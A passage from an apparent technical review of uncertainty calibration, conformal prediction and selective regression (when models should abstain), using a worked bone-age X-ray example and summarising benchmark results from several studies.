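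Choosing settings that improved results on validation data also improved them on random splits and under soft shift, but under hard shift the validation and test improvements were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Good results on the original data could therefore mislead someone in practice. On the air-pollution data, a deep ensemble trained on data from before December had intervals that contained at least 93% of held-out targets from that period, but only 77% to 84% of targets from December to March.

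Under hard shift, the ensemble's interval widths still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its errors. Much of its overconfidence therefore came from the widths being too small overall.

Another method recalibrates its intervals using the held-out cases most similar to the new data, and abstains by giving no finite interval when there are too few of them. It abstained on 98% of cases in the extrapolation datasets, which is appropriate because every case there was unfamiliar. Its intervals were not always reliable when it did answer. For older concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and its intervals contained 67% of those targets. It answered 32% of the winter air-pollution cases, and its intervals contained 95% of those targets, but similarity between inputs cannot guarantee such coverage when the relation between inputs and target may have changed.

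Volkov and colleagues found an even sharper fall for steel strength, using decision trees instead of neural networks. Their 90% conformal intervals contained 91% of targets on a random split, 83% for unseen grades of steel, 76% for unseen families of steel and 38% for data from unseen sources. The average interval was only 9% wider for unseen sources than on the random split, so a user would have seen little sign that coverage had fallen. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a similar pattern in classification, where calibration gets worse as inputs become more corrupted.

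Ensembles sometimes do become less certain on unfamiliar data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) moved the highest and lowest values of two important inputs from the training data to the test data. On California house prices, scaled to between 0 and 1, the variance between the members of a deep ensemble rose from 0.001 to 0.386. The ensemble's mean squared error was only about 0.03, so its uncertainty estimates were far too high on average. A single network had a mean squared error of about 0.29 but an average predicted variance of 0.044. A few extreme inputs may dominate these averages. On a small diabetes dataset, the same procedure barely changed the errors, so it was appropriate that the ensemble's predicted variance barely changed either.

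There is less evidence on pretrained regressors. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, learns from a huge number of synthetic datasets and then predicts targets in a new dataset without further training. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates depend closely on how its developers generated those synthetic datasets. In nine test problems in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's own intervals contained between 88% and 95% of targets, while conformal versions contained about 95%. *TabReliBench* (2026) ranks 12 model configurations by the error in their interval coverage on 81 regression datasets. For 80% intervals, the pretrained model TabICLv2 had an average rank of 3.6, compared with 7.6 for BART, an older Bayesian method based on decision trees.

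These figures suggest that pretrained models can be fairly well calibrated on ordinary data, but they do not measure the effect of a shift. Gaussian processes also start from explicit assumptions about likely functions, and their coverage can depend heavily on those assumptions. In the engineering benchmark, replacing one standard smoothness assumption with another raised interval coverage from 8% to 48% on the heating data but lowered it from 100% to 80% on the ship-engine data. A pretrained model's intervals for unfamiliar inputs may depend just as strongly on whether its synthetic training data resemble the real problem.

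## Can recalibration or conformal prediction repair the estimates?

Recalibration uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's uncertainty estimates. It can correct estimates that are too small overall, but the usual methods don't change how inputs are ranked by uncertainty, so at a fixed acceptance rate the system still accepts the same cases. Conformal prediction guarantees interval coverage on average, but the guarantee can fail on the cases a system selects to answer.

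Suppose a hospital has nine X-rays with known bone ages that the network was not trained on. (A real calibration set should contain hundreds.) The table gives the half-width of the network's own 80% interval, which is 1.282 predicted standard deviations, rounded to whole months. The last column is the size of the error minus the half-width, so it is negative when the interval contains the target.

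| X-ray | Error (months) | Predicted standard deviation | Half-width | Distance outside interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | −6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | +12 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | −5 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | +20 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | −3 | 6 | 8 | −5 |
| 7 | +9 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | −16 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | +8 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The 80% intervals contain only four of the nine targets, so the network is overconfident.

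### Rescaling the predictive distribution

Variance scaling, which Wibbeke and colleagues credit to Levi and colleagues, multiplies every predicted variance by the same number. For Gaussian predictions, the likelihood is highest when this number is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. The ratios for the nine targets are 0.25, 2.25, 9, 1, 16, 0.25, 2.25, 4 and 1, which average 4. Every standard deviation therefore doubles, and the new 80% intervals contain seven of the nine targets.

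Variance scaling keeps the Gaussian shape, but quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in 2018, can change the shape as well as the width. For each held-out X-ray, it takes the probability Z that the model assigned to values below the true one. It then fits a rising curve that maps each stated probability to the share of Z values at or below it. Here the lowest Z is 0.023, from a true value two standard deviations below the prediction, and the highest is 0.99997, from a true value four standard deviations above it. If the nine sorted Z values stand for the levels 10%, 20%, and so on to 90%, the recalibrated 80% interval runs from two standard deviations below the prediction to four above. It is lopsided because the network's largest errors were underestimates, although with nine cases this could easily be chance.

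Both methods apply one correction to every input, so interval widths stay proportional to the predicted standard deviations. The inputs keep the same order of uncertainty, so the risk-acceptance curve doesn't change.

### Conformal intervals

Split conformal prediction needs only the sizes of the held-out errors. With n held-out cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, it takes the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

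(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

For 80% intervals and nine cases, this is the eighth smallest error. The sorted errors are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 16 and 20, so every new interval extends 16 months on either side of its prediction.

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from intervals that already vary between inputs. A model first learns a lower and an upper percentile by quantile regression. Each held-out case then gets a score:

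score = max(lower end − target, target − upper end)

This is the last column of the table if we treat the network's intervals as a quantile model's output. The eighth smallest score is 7, so both ends of every new interval move outward by seven months.

The next table shows what each method does to the 80% intervals of two new X-rays, in months from the prediction.

| Method | Predicted standard deviation 4 | Predicted standard deviation 8 |
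|---|---|---|
| No correction | −5 to +5 | −10 to +10 |
| Variance scaling | −10.3 to +10.3 | −20.5 to +20.5 |
| Quantile recalibration | −8 to +16 | −16 to +32 |
| Split conformal | −16 to +16 | −16 to +16 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | −12 to +12 | −17 to +17 |

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The conformal guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the interval contains the target. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds for any model and any shape of errors. Even a badly biased network gets the right coverage, but its intervals are wide.

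With only nine held-out cases, conformal prediction cannot give a finite 95% interval. It would need the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so it returns an infinite interval. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out cases.

The conformal coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. For continuous scores, the true coverage of 80% intervals has a standard deviation across calibration sets of about 12 percentage points with nine calibration cases and 1.3 points with 1,000. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, the intervals from every conformal method contained at least 94.6% of targets on each of the seven datasets without shift, close to the nominal 95%.

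Coverage can still be very poor for some inputs. In the example where a flat line approximates a parabola, 90% split conformal intervals extend about 0.50 on either side of the line. They contain 90% of all targets but only about 5% of those at the ends of the range, where the line is off by 0.67.

No method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024, *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*). A conformal interval with such a guarantee would have to be infinitely long, according to *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019). The held-out data rarely include another case with exactly the same input, so we cannot use them to rule out targets far from the prediction at that input.

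### Conformalized selective regression

Sokol and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when to abstain. Conformal scores come from the model's errors on held-out data, so they include its bias, unlike the conditional variance that Sokol and colleagues criticize. An uncertainty measure based on these scores should be less overconfident and lead to better rejections.

Their algorithm splits the data into 70% for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. It trains a lower and an upper quantile model, then uses the calibration data to find the offset q, as in conformalized quantile regression. The width of the interval for input x is

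W(x) = upper(x) − lower(x) + 2q

The system answers when W(x) is below a threshold. The experiments use 95% intervals and several kinds of quantile model, including random forests, boosted decision trees and neural networks.

They compared this with two earlier methods that use predicted variance, the fair selective regression of Shah and colleagues and the plug-in rule of Denis and colleagues. For the plug-in rule, they estimated the mean and variance from the ten nearest neighbours. All methods made the same predictions and differed only in which ones they rejected. The table gives the area under each method's risk-acceptance curve (lower is better) on the four main datasets.

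| Dataset | Conformal width | Shah and colleagues | Denis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.328 | 0.505 | 0.381 |
| Reoffending | 0.705 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Medical expenses | 0.484 | 0.655 | 0.588 |
| Law students | 0.838 | 0.897 | 0.877 |

The conformal method also did best on 20 of 25 further datasets, the nearest-neighbour method on three and the fair method on two. At acceptance rates from 80% to 95%, the conformal method had lower errors than the other two in more than 80% of comparisons. These results come from the October 2024 version, and a journal version followed in *Discover Data* in 2026.

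Sokol and colleagues also propose a new way to pick the acceptance rate. They divide each mean squared error by the largest one among all the methods, then choose the point on the curve closest to the ideal of zero error and full acceptance, so the choice depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose a method has an error of 30 when it answers everything and 10 when it answers 60%. If 30 is the largest error in the comparison, the distances from the ideal are 1 and 0.52, so answering 60% looks better. If another method has an error of 120, the distances are 0.25 and 0.41, and answering everything looks better.

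### The constant offset

The conformal step adds the same amount, 2q, to the width of every interval, so it does not change which intervals are narrowest. At any acceptance rate, the system rejects the same inputs with or without it. The predictions are the interval midpoints, and these also stay the same because both ends move outward equally. The risk-acceptance curve and the area under it therefore do not change.

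The advantage over the two baselines must come from the quantile models. Sokol and colleagues' comparison of these models with other uncertainty estimates is useful, but it does not test whether conformal calibration improves selection. The nearest-neighbour baseline may also have been easy to beat. Even if ten neighbours have exactly the right error variance, estimating that variance from their squared errors gives a relative standard error of about 45%. A rule that answers the inputs with the lowest estimates will then often select inputs whose variance has been underestimated.

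Their argument from bias is partly correct, because the held-out errors include the model's bias. But a single offset does not identify which inputs the bias affects. In an earlier example, group A had a noise variance of 1 and no bias, while group B had a noise variance of 0.25 and a bias of 2. If the raw intervals reflect only the noise, their 90% half-widths are 1.64 for A and 0.82 for B. Calibrating on equal numbers of points from each group gives an offset of 1.60.

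| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 1 | 4.25 |
| Raw half-width | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Half-width after one shared offset | 3.25 | 2.42 |
| Coverage after one shared offset | 99.9% | 80% |
| Half-width after separate offsets | 1.64 | 2.64 |

Overall coverage is now 90%, but group B still has the narrower intervals, so a system that answers half of the inputs still answers group B, with a selective risk of 4.25.

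Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before calibrating doesn't help either. It multiplies all the widths by the same number instead of adding the same number to each, so their order again stays the same. Calibrating each group separately, which researchers call Mondrian conformal prediction, does work. Group B then has the wider intervals (last row), so the system answers group A first. This method requires knowing the groups in advance and having enough held-out cases from each.

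The conformal step does make it possible to set a meaningful threshold on interval width. In the bone-age example, suppose the hospital wants answers only when the 80% interval is less than 28 months wide. The raw widths are between 10 and 20 months, so the system answers all nine X-rays. After calibration, the widths are between 24 and 34 months, and it answers only the first five. A threshold of 14 months on the raw widths would select the same five, but the hospital would need the calibration data to know to choose 14.

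### Coverage among the answered cases

Intervals with the right coverage on average can still cover too few of the cases a system answers. Rubi and Katz measured this on 18 tabular datasets, using intervals that a network had learned directly, with a nominal coverage of 95%. When the system answered only the roughly 70% of cases with the narrowest intervals, median coverage on those cases was 88.7%, and coverage on wine quality was only 70.1%. Wide intervals miss the true value less often, so rejecting them leaves most of the misses among the answered cases.

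Selecting cases by their predicted value causes the same problem. Bao and colleagues found that 90% conformal intervals contained the prices of only 61.5% of the houses in a selected set.

Model bias alone can cause such a failure. A simulation in *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) keeps an interval only if it lies entirely above zero. The input x is standard Gaussian, the true mean is (2x² + 1)/6 and the noise variance is 1/4. One of the biased models predicts x²/2. These formulas imply that its 90% conformal intervals extend about 0.90 either side of the prediction, and that about 18% of them lie above zero. Of those, about 19% miss their targets instead of 10%, because the highest predictions are also the most overestimated. If the model predicted the true mean, its errors would have the same distribution at every input,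 so selecting by input would leave the miss rate at 10%.

The usual measure of this failure is the false coverage-statement rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets. (If the system reports none, the share counts as zero.) Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a correction for a related problem in 2005. It multiplies the allowed miss rate by the share of cases selected, so if a system reports intervals for about a tenth of its cases, 90% intervals become 99% intervals. Bao and colleagues prove that this controls the rate in the conformal setting if the selection threshold does not depend on the held-out data. But the intervals are wider than necessary, because the correction ignores how the system chose the cases.

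Their own method, like that of Jin and Ren, calibrates only on held-out cases that the selection rule would have selected. In the house-price example, this raised coverage among the selected houses to 91.4%. The proof requires independent cases from the same distribution and a selection threshold that does not depend on which cases are held out and which are new, such as a fixed number or a percentile of the two sets combined. Each selected interval then misses the true value with probability at most α. If no two errors are equal and the system always selects at least one case, the false coverage-statement rate is also at most about 1/(k + 1) below α, where k is the number of selected held-out cases.

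Taking the ten best new cases breaks the condition on the threshold, because the threshold then depends only on the new data. For such rules, Bao and colleagues use a slightly higher threshold on the held-out cases and again prove that the rate is at most α. If the threshold depends on both sets unequally, they prove only a bound on how far the rate can exceed α, under mild assumptions about the distribution.

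In the bone-age example, the hospital's rule selects the first five X-rays, whose scores are −3, 1, 7, −1 and 14. With five cases, the offset for an 80% interval is the fifth smallest score, so it rises from 7 to 14. The intervals for such X-rays are now 38 or 40 months wide and no longer meet the 28-month limit that led to their selection. A hospital that wants intervals to be both narrow and reliable needs a method that handles both requirements together. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) provides one for requirements such as that an interval exclude a range of normal values. The method widens the intervals until those that still meet the requirement have the stated error rate.

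*Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* explains that coverage is possible among the answered cases because they form a group large enough to calibrate, even though coverage at every input is impossible. As the group shrinks towards a single input, the intervals become infinitely long.

As with Jin and Ren's method, the system does not choose better cases. If it answers only group B, calibrating on group B gives intervals with the right coverage and a half-width of 2.64, but the selective risk is still 4.25.

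### Limiting the loss itself

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) guarantees a limit on the loss from answered cases instead of on the miss rate of intervals. Bai and Jin note that Sokol and colleagues use conformal prediction for selection without controlling the error among the selected cases. Their own method, SCoRE, works with any trained model and any loss between 0 and 1. To use it for bone age, a hospital could cap squared errors at 900 squared months, so that an error of more than 30 months counts as 30, and divide the capped values by 900. A limit of 81 squared months then becomes α = 0.09.

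SCoRE offers two guarantees. The first limits the expected loss per incoming case, counting abstentions as zero. If the limit is a capped squared error of 81, the total over 1,000 X-rays is at most 81,000 on average. If the system answers only 100 of them, the average error on those 100 could be as high as 810. This guarantee suits a hospital that can tolerate a fixed total error. The second guarantee limits the average loss per answered case, which is closer to the selective risk.

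Both guarantees rely on an e-value, E, which SCoRE computes for each new case from the held-out data. E is never negative, and SCoRE constructs it so that L × E is at most 1 on average, where L is the case's unknown loss. For the first guarantee, the system answers when E is at least 1/α. Then α × E is at least 1 for every answered case, so the loss L is at most α × L × E. Abstentions add no loss, so the expected loss is at most α. The second guarantee requires comparing the e-values of all the new cases.

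The proof holds for any score used to rank cases, but it requires exchangeable data. Bai and Jin extend the method to some distribution shifts. In a drug-discovery dataset, the average cost of pursuing the selected compounds stayed below the chosen limit. In partly simulated hospital data with 50 patients a day, the method kept the total squared error close to its limit.

With a poor ranking, the system has to abstain more to keep the guarantee. If it ranks groups A and B by noise variance, its selective risk is 4.25 when it answers only group B and falls to 2.625 when it answers everyone. No acceptance rate meets a limit of 1.5, although answering group A alone would give a risk of 1. The hospital then loses useful answers because of the overconfident score, but it is not exposed to unexpected errors. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all answered cases, so the risk for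 a minority group can still exceed the limit.

### Reweighting for a new population

Conformal intervals lose their guarantee under distribution shift, as the results on shifted images showed. One kind of shift is correctable in principle. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of targets for each input stays the same. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that conformal prediction remains valid if each held-out case counts in proportion to

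w(x) = density of x in the new population / density of x in the held-out data

Suppose X-rays with predicted standard deviations of 6 or 8 have a weight of 3 at a new hospital, and the others have a weight of 1. The nine held-out cases then have a total weight of 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 17. We add the new X-ray's own weight to this total because its error is unknown and could be the largest. If the new X-ray has a weight of 3, the total is 20, and an 80% interval must account for a weight of 16. We add up the weights of the held-out cases, starting with the smallest error, and reach 16 at the case with an error of 16 months, so the interval's half-width is 16 months. An unfamiliar X-ray with a weight of 5 would raise the total to 22, and the interval would have to account for 17.6. The held-out cases provide only 17, so the interval is infinite and the system abstains.

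Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 17² / 41, or about 7 instead of 9. On the six datasets in the engineering benchmark where the mix of cases changed gradually, weighting raised average coverage of 95% intervals from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. But the system abstained on 26% of cases, mostly where the effective sample size was small. Replacing the estimated weights with the exact ones raised abstention to 28%, so errors in the weights did not cause the abstentions.

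The exact weights are normally unknown. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) choose them by kernel mean matching, which makes the weighted held-out inputs resemble a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new population. They cap each weight at 30 so that a few cases don't dominate. A selective version also picks the half of the new cases that the held-out data can match best and abstains on the rest.

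The weighting was tested on five classification tasks that predict molecular properties. These tasks produce sets of labels instead of intervals, but the weighting works the same way for regression. The test molecules were the 15% farthest from the average molecule. The table shows the average gap between actual and nominal coverage, in percentage points, over nominal levels from 50% to 90%. The density-estimate column shows results for an earlier method that estimates the two densities separately.

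| Task | No weights | Density estimate | Mean matching | Mean matching, half answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Entry into the brain | 42.4 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV inhibition | 18.5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Laghuvarapu and colleagues report a 55% smaller average gap than with density estimates, but this is for the selective version, which skips half of the molecules, while the density method predicts for all of them. When both predict for every molecule, the reduction is about 19%, so most of the improvement came from abstaining on unfamiliar molecules.

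On the task of predicting entry into the brain, the gap was still 21 points after the system had skipped half of the molecules. The experiments fixed the share of answered cases at 50% for every task, so the system may have made predictions for many molecules without good matches in the held-out data. The theoretical bound on the coverage gap is loose in such cases. At 95% confidence, one term of the bound is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. This term is 62 percentage points for an effective sample size of 100, and reducing it to 5 points would require an effective sample size of about 15,500.

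Weighting the inputs cannot correct a change in the relation between input and target, such as when radiologists at the new hospital assign higher bone ages to the same images. The weights stay close to 1, and the system keeps making predictions, with intervals around the wrong ages.

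## What besides predicted variance can decide when to abstain?

Recalibration usually doesn't change the ranking of cases by uncertainty, so a system that answers the wrong cases needs a different score. One option is to train a selection rule on the model's errors, which include its bias. Other rules compute a new score from the model's outputs, so they miss any error that doesn't show up in those outputs.

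### A gate trained with the predictor

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) gave a network a second output, a gate value between 0 and 1 for each input. The system answers when the gate value is above a threshold. For a chosen acceptance rate c, training minimizes

loss = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ × max(0, c − average gate value)²

where gᵢ is the gate value and ℓᵢ the squared error of training case i. The first term is the selective risk, with each case weighted by its gate value. Raising the gate value of one case increases this term if the case's error is above the current selective risk, and reduces it otherwise. Training therefore closes the gate on cases with large errors, while the second term stops it from closing on too many. A third output predicts the target for every training case, and its squared error makes up half of the total loss. Without it, the network would concentrate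 on a fraction of the cases before it had learned useful features.

Because the gate learns from errors, it can take bias into account. In the earlier example with bias, a rule that ranks by noise variance answers group B first, although its average squared error is 4.25, compared with 1 for group A. If all gate values start out equal, the selective risk is 2.625, so training opens the gate for group A and closes it for group B. But this works only if the training errors resemble the errors on new cases. If the network fits every training target exactly, the training errors are all zero and the gate can't learn from them which cases to reject.

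The only regression test used 1,030 samples of concrete. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the network's mean squared error was 27.9, compared with 33.7 for a network that abstained according to Monte Carlo dropout. Its error was 13–17% lower at acceptance rates from 60% to 80%, and 7% lower at 50%. The paper's text gives the improvement as 26.81% to 30.48%, but those numbers are the network's mean squared errors at acceptance rates of 50% and 80%.

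### Wide intervals and missed targets

Rubi and Katz add gates to a network that predicts intervals. The network outputs a lower end L, an upper end U and a number v between 0 and 1, and its prediction is

prediction = v × U + (1 − v) × L

The prediction always lies inside the interval. If the target does too, the error cannot exceed the interval's width. For an interval from 110 to 130 months and v = 0.5, the prediction is 120 months, and any target inside the interval is at most 10 months away. If the true age is 150 months, the error is 30 months even though the interval is only 20 months wide. Rejecting wide intervals therefore limits the error only when the interval contains the target.

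The network has two gates and answers only when both accept. Each gate has its own loss and acceptance budget. The interval gate's loss is the average width of the accepted intervals that contain their targets, plus a penalty if the accepted intervals contain fewer than 95% of their targets. The value gate's loss is the squared error of the accepted predictions.

If each gate accepts 85% of cases, the system answers at least 70%, even if the two gates reject entirely different cases. Rubi and Katz add a penalty for falling below this minimum, which they say keeps the gates from rejecting different cases. But any two gates that meet their acceptance budgets already reach the minimum, so the penalty cannot have that effect.

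Rubi and Katz compared several scores on 18 tabular datasets. The AUROC columns in the table below show how well each score predicts interval misses and large errors. For interval misses, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen miss has a worse score than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Large errors are those above the median among targets inside their intervals. The last two columns show the area under the risk curve for each score, on a scale where 0 is the result of ranking by interval width and 1 is the result of an oracle that ranks cases by their actual loss. They computed these two columns for a version with a single gate.

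| Score | Interval misses (AUROC) | Large errors (AUROC) | Gap closed, point error | Gap closed, interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 | | |
| Value gate | 0.71 | 0.65 | | |
| Single gate | | | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble disagreement on predictions | 0.58 | 0.61 | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement on interval ends | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.37 | −0.55 |

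Interval width predicts large errors better than either gate does, but it is worse than random guessing at predicting which intervals will miss the true value, because narrow intervals miss more often than wide ones. A conformal offset would not change how width ranks the predictions.

The interval score in the last column is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the target. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the target and the interval. If the interval runs from 110 to 130 months and the target is 133, the score is 20 + 40 × 3 = 140. At an acceptance rate of about 70%, the intervals accepted by the width rule missed 11.3% of targets, compared with 5.4% for learned selection. Learned selection accepted intervals that were 9.3% wider but reduced the penalty for misses by 71%. All of these figures are medians across datasets. Learned selection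 offers no guarantee, and on wine quality its accepted intervals contained only 81% of targets.

The ensemble had five interval networks, and its results are measured against its own width ranking and its own oracle. Ranking predictions by disagreement between the networks usually gave worse selection than ranking them by the width of the ensemble's intervals. For point error, disagreement did worse on 18 of 20 datasets, including two image datasets.

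Comparing the gate with interval width somewhat overstates the gate's advantage. Both rules rank the same network's predictions, but that network was trained to do well on the cases the gate accepts, so its intervals for other cases may be poor. A practical alternative is to train an ordinary interval network and reject its widest intervals. At 70% acceptance, the gated system had a lower root mean squared error than this alternative on 14 of the 18 datasets, but the median improvement was only about 4%. When Rubi and Katz trained a gate on an interval network whose weights were already fixed, the error at 50% acceptance was typically 5.6% higher than with joint training.

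### Where the learned gate stops helping

The gate's advantage over width was larger on datasets where width and error were more strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.54 across 20 datasets). On the power-plant output and air pollution datasets, the gate closed only about 15% of the gap in point error. Rubi and Katz explain that error sizes vary little between inputs there, which leaves little variation for a gate to detect.

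At 70% acceptance, the two-gate system had a lower error than SelectiveNet on 14 of the 18 tabular datasets. Its error was clearly higher on two nearly noise-free datasets, which describe a robot arm and ship propulsion.

The two-gate method also did worse than SelectiveNet at predicting age on a dataset of about 172,000 celebrity photographs. At acceptance rates between 70% and 80%, a typical two-gate configuration had a mean absolute error of 8.2 years, compared with 6.3 for SelectiveNet. The ordinary interval network had an error of 7.7 years while predicting an age for every photograph, so here joint training increased the error more than abstention reduced it.

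On bone age, the two systems had similar errors, 15.9 months for SelectiveNet and 16.2 for a typical two-gate configuration. The ordinary interval network's error was 20.7 months without abstention. All three errors are large for this task, since another network achieved 4.56 months on images from the same collection.

### Refitting on resampled data

Another way to judge a prediction is to refit the model on resampled copies of the training data. Pugnana and colleagues build a 95% interval for each input from about √n refits, where n is the number of training cases, and abstain when the interval is wide. They tested this on 69 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees instead of neural networks.

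At an acceptance rate of 50%, the mean squared error fell by about 45% on average. It fell by only 10.8% with a plug-in rule, which used a second model trained on the squared residuals of the training data. But the study counted a run as no improvement if the system answered too few cases, and the plug-in rule met its acceptance target in only about 41% of runs. If that share also holds at 50% acceptance, the plug-in rule reduced the error by about 26% on average in the runs that met the target. Pugnana and colleagues attribute the missed targets to overfitting. With residuals from cross-validation instead, the system met its target about 90% of the time.

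Prediction intervals based on refitting a model are sometimes meant to cover model bias, but refitting cannot reveal an error that every refit shares. Suppose a straight line is fitted to y = x² plus noise of variance 0.01, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The refitted lines tilt slightly, so they differ least at x = 0 and most at the ends. A system that used these differences to choose which half of the inputs to answer would answer those between −0.5 and 0.5. Its mean squared error would be 0.078, compared with 0.099 for all inputs. Answering the half where the line is most accurate, around x = ±0.58, would reduce the error to 0.035.

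### Expected regret

The rule in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* abstains when the expected regret, the excess loss over the best possible prediction, is high. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a posterior distribution over possible models. If model θ is the true one, the best answer is its mean m_θ(x), and answering a instead adds (a − m_θ(x))² to the expected squared error. Averaging this over the posterior gives

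expected regret = Var(m_θ(x)) + (a − average of m_θ(x))²

The best answer is the posterior average, which makes the second term zero. The system then answers if the posterior variance of the means is at most δ, the penalty for abstaining. This variance is the usual Bayesian estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the paper's contribution is to show which decision problem it solves.

The proof assumes that the true model is drawn from the prior, so the prior must be right and the model family must contain the true model. The only experiment met both conditions by drawing the coefficients of cubic curves from the same prior that the predictor used. The predictor was also given the noise variance. Over 3,000 trials, ranking by expected regret gave the lowest actual regret at every training-set size. With little data, ranking by total uncertainty did nearly as well.

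An overconfident prior can hide a large regret. Suppose the prior for bone age in children with a rare condition has a mean of 120 months and a standard deviation of 1 month, but the true mean is 130. After four readings with a noise variance of 36, the posterior variance is 0.9. The prediction has moved only a tenth of the way towards the readings, to about 121 months, so the actual regret is about 81. More readings would eventually correct this error.

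More data do not help if the model family is wrong. When Bayesian regression fits a line to 10,000 points from the parabola, the expected regret at x = 1 is about 0.000004, but the actual regret is 0.44.

### Targets that are not Gaussian

Variance can be a poor summary of a skewed distribution or one with several peaks. Dombry and Zaoui rank inputs by the expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the true distribution, which they call its entropy. For a cumulative distribution F, it is

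entropy = ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du

The entropy associated with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the expected CRPS when outcomes follow the predicted distribution. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, this entropy is s/√π, so ranking Gaussian predictions by it gives the same order as ranking them by variance.

Variance and entropy can rank predictions differently when the distributions differ in shape. Suppose the distribution for one X-ray puts 99% of its probability at 120 months and 1% at 60 months, to allow for a mislabelled image. Its variance is 35.6 and its entropy is 0.59. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 months has a lower variance, 25, but a higher entropy, 2.8. Which ranking is better depends on whether a rare error of 60 months should count in proportion to its size or to its square.

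In practice, the system has to use the entropy of the predicted distribution. The expected CRPS is the entropy of the true distribution plus a term for the difference between the predicted and true distributions, and the predicted entropy omits that term. If the model predicts a Gaussian with a mean of 120 months and a standard deviation of 6, but the true distribution is a Gaussian with a mean of 128 and the same standard deviation, the predicted entropy is 3.4 months and the expected CRPS is 6.2.

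Dombry and Zaoui tested the rule with random forests and nearest neighbours on three small datasets. On the concrete strength dataset, rejecting half of the cases reduced the forest's CRPS from 3.55 to 2.61. The nearest-neighbour method still had a CRPS of 3.63 after rejecting 90% of cases, so switching to the forest helped more than abstaining.

Fishkov and colleagues derive several scores from deep ensembles of Gaussian networks by treating each member in turn as if it were the true distribution. The table compares three versions of each score. The noise version uses only the members' predicted uncertainty, the epistemic version uses only the differences between members, and the total version combines both. Lower values mean better selection. Differences of about 0.007 are within the reported variation.

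| Scoring rule | Total | Noise | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.356 | 0.339 |
| Logarithmic | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.397 |
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.357 | 0.325 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.356 | 0.514 |

The choice of scoring rule matters much more for epistemic uncertainty than for total uncertainty, where it makes little difference. Differences between ensemble members still cannot reveal an error they all share.

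A user may also want the most likely value instead of the mean. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability. In the earlier example with targets near x³ + 50 or x³ − 50, this region is two short intervals, one around each group. Their total width is small, but predicting the centre of one group still gives an expected squared error of 5,009, because the target is in the other group half of the time.

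One version of the score averages the region's size over all probability levels. In simulations with Gaussian, skewed and two-peaked targets, it was a better basis for abstaining than variance or entropy. However, the formula for total uncertainty uses the true distribution, which Goring and colleagues supplied in these tests. The score could therefore account for the model's errors in a way that is impossible when that distribution is unknown. The theory also assumes that the model family contains the true distribution.

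### Labels and shifted data

All of these methods need labelled data to train the predictor, but most can set the threshold with unlabelled inputs. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use puts the acceptance rate within 4.3 percentage points of its target with 95% probability. Measuring the selective risk still requires held-out labels.

| Rule | What it needs besides labelled training data | Test under shift |
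|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Unlabelled inputs | None |
| Rubi and Katz | Unlabelled inputs | Inputs with unusually large errors |
| Pugnana and colleagues | Unlabelled inputs | None |
| Expected regret | A prior | None |
| Dombry and Zaoui | Unlabelled inputs | None |
| Fishkov and colleagues | Several trained networks | Detecting unfamiliar images |
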